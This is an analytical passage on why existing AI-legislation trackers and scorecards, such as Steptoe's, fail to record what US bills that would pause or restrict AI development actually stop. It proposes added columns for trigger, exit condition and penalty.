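Bill trackers rarely contain the information a profile needs. Steptoe's tracker, last updated on 3 August 2026, gives each bill's name, sponsors, main provisions and status. It sorts bills into four subjects: consumer protection and civil liberties, restrictions on developers and deployers, employment, and instructions to the federal government. It has no fields for what a bill stops, what triggers the stop or how long the stop lasts.

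As a result, very different bills share a category. The data-centre moratorium, the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act are listed under restrictions on developers and deployers, along with bills on sports betting and on chatbots in children's toys. All three are marked "Introduced", so the status column doesn't separate them. The descriptions include some of the missing details, such as the 45-day and 90-day orders, but a reader has to read each one to find them.

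Searching by keyword is not much better. A search of the tracker for "moratorium" finds Sanders's data-centre bill, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors in the House. It also finds the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which would suspend certain state AI laws and leave developers freer than before. The same search could easily miss Senator Hawley's S. 321, which Steptoe summarises as prohibiting American developers from advancing AI capabilities within China. That bill would also stop development, but its geographic scope is unusual, and few people would look for it under "pause".

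Other trackers record what lawmakers promise to do rather than what their bills contain. Lau and colleagues describe one at Tech Policy Press that collects lawmakers' statements about investigating technology companies, sorted by topics such as data centres and chips. It helps predict what committees will do in January, but a promise to hold a hearing does not count as a stop on AI development.

Scorecards usually grade people. The League of Conservation Voters, for example, rates members of Congress by their votes on selected environmental measures. That method is of little use here because none of the bills in the table has reached a floor vote. A scorecard could count co-sponsors instead, but it would give the same mark to members who co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill because they support the ban, the pause or only the new department.

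An ordinary tracker would be much more useful for this purpose with five extra columns: activity, systems, trigger, exit condition and penalty. Those columns would all be blank for one bill on Steptoe's list, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, because it forbids nothing and passes none of the tests. The bill, which has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, would let companies agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models without breaking antitrust law, as long as they gave written notice first. Competitors that agree to hold back their products currently risk an antitrust case, so the bill would remove that obstacle to a joint pause on releases.
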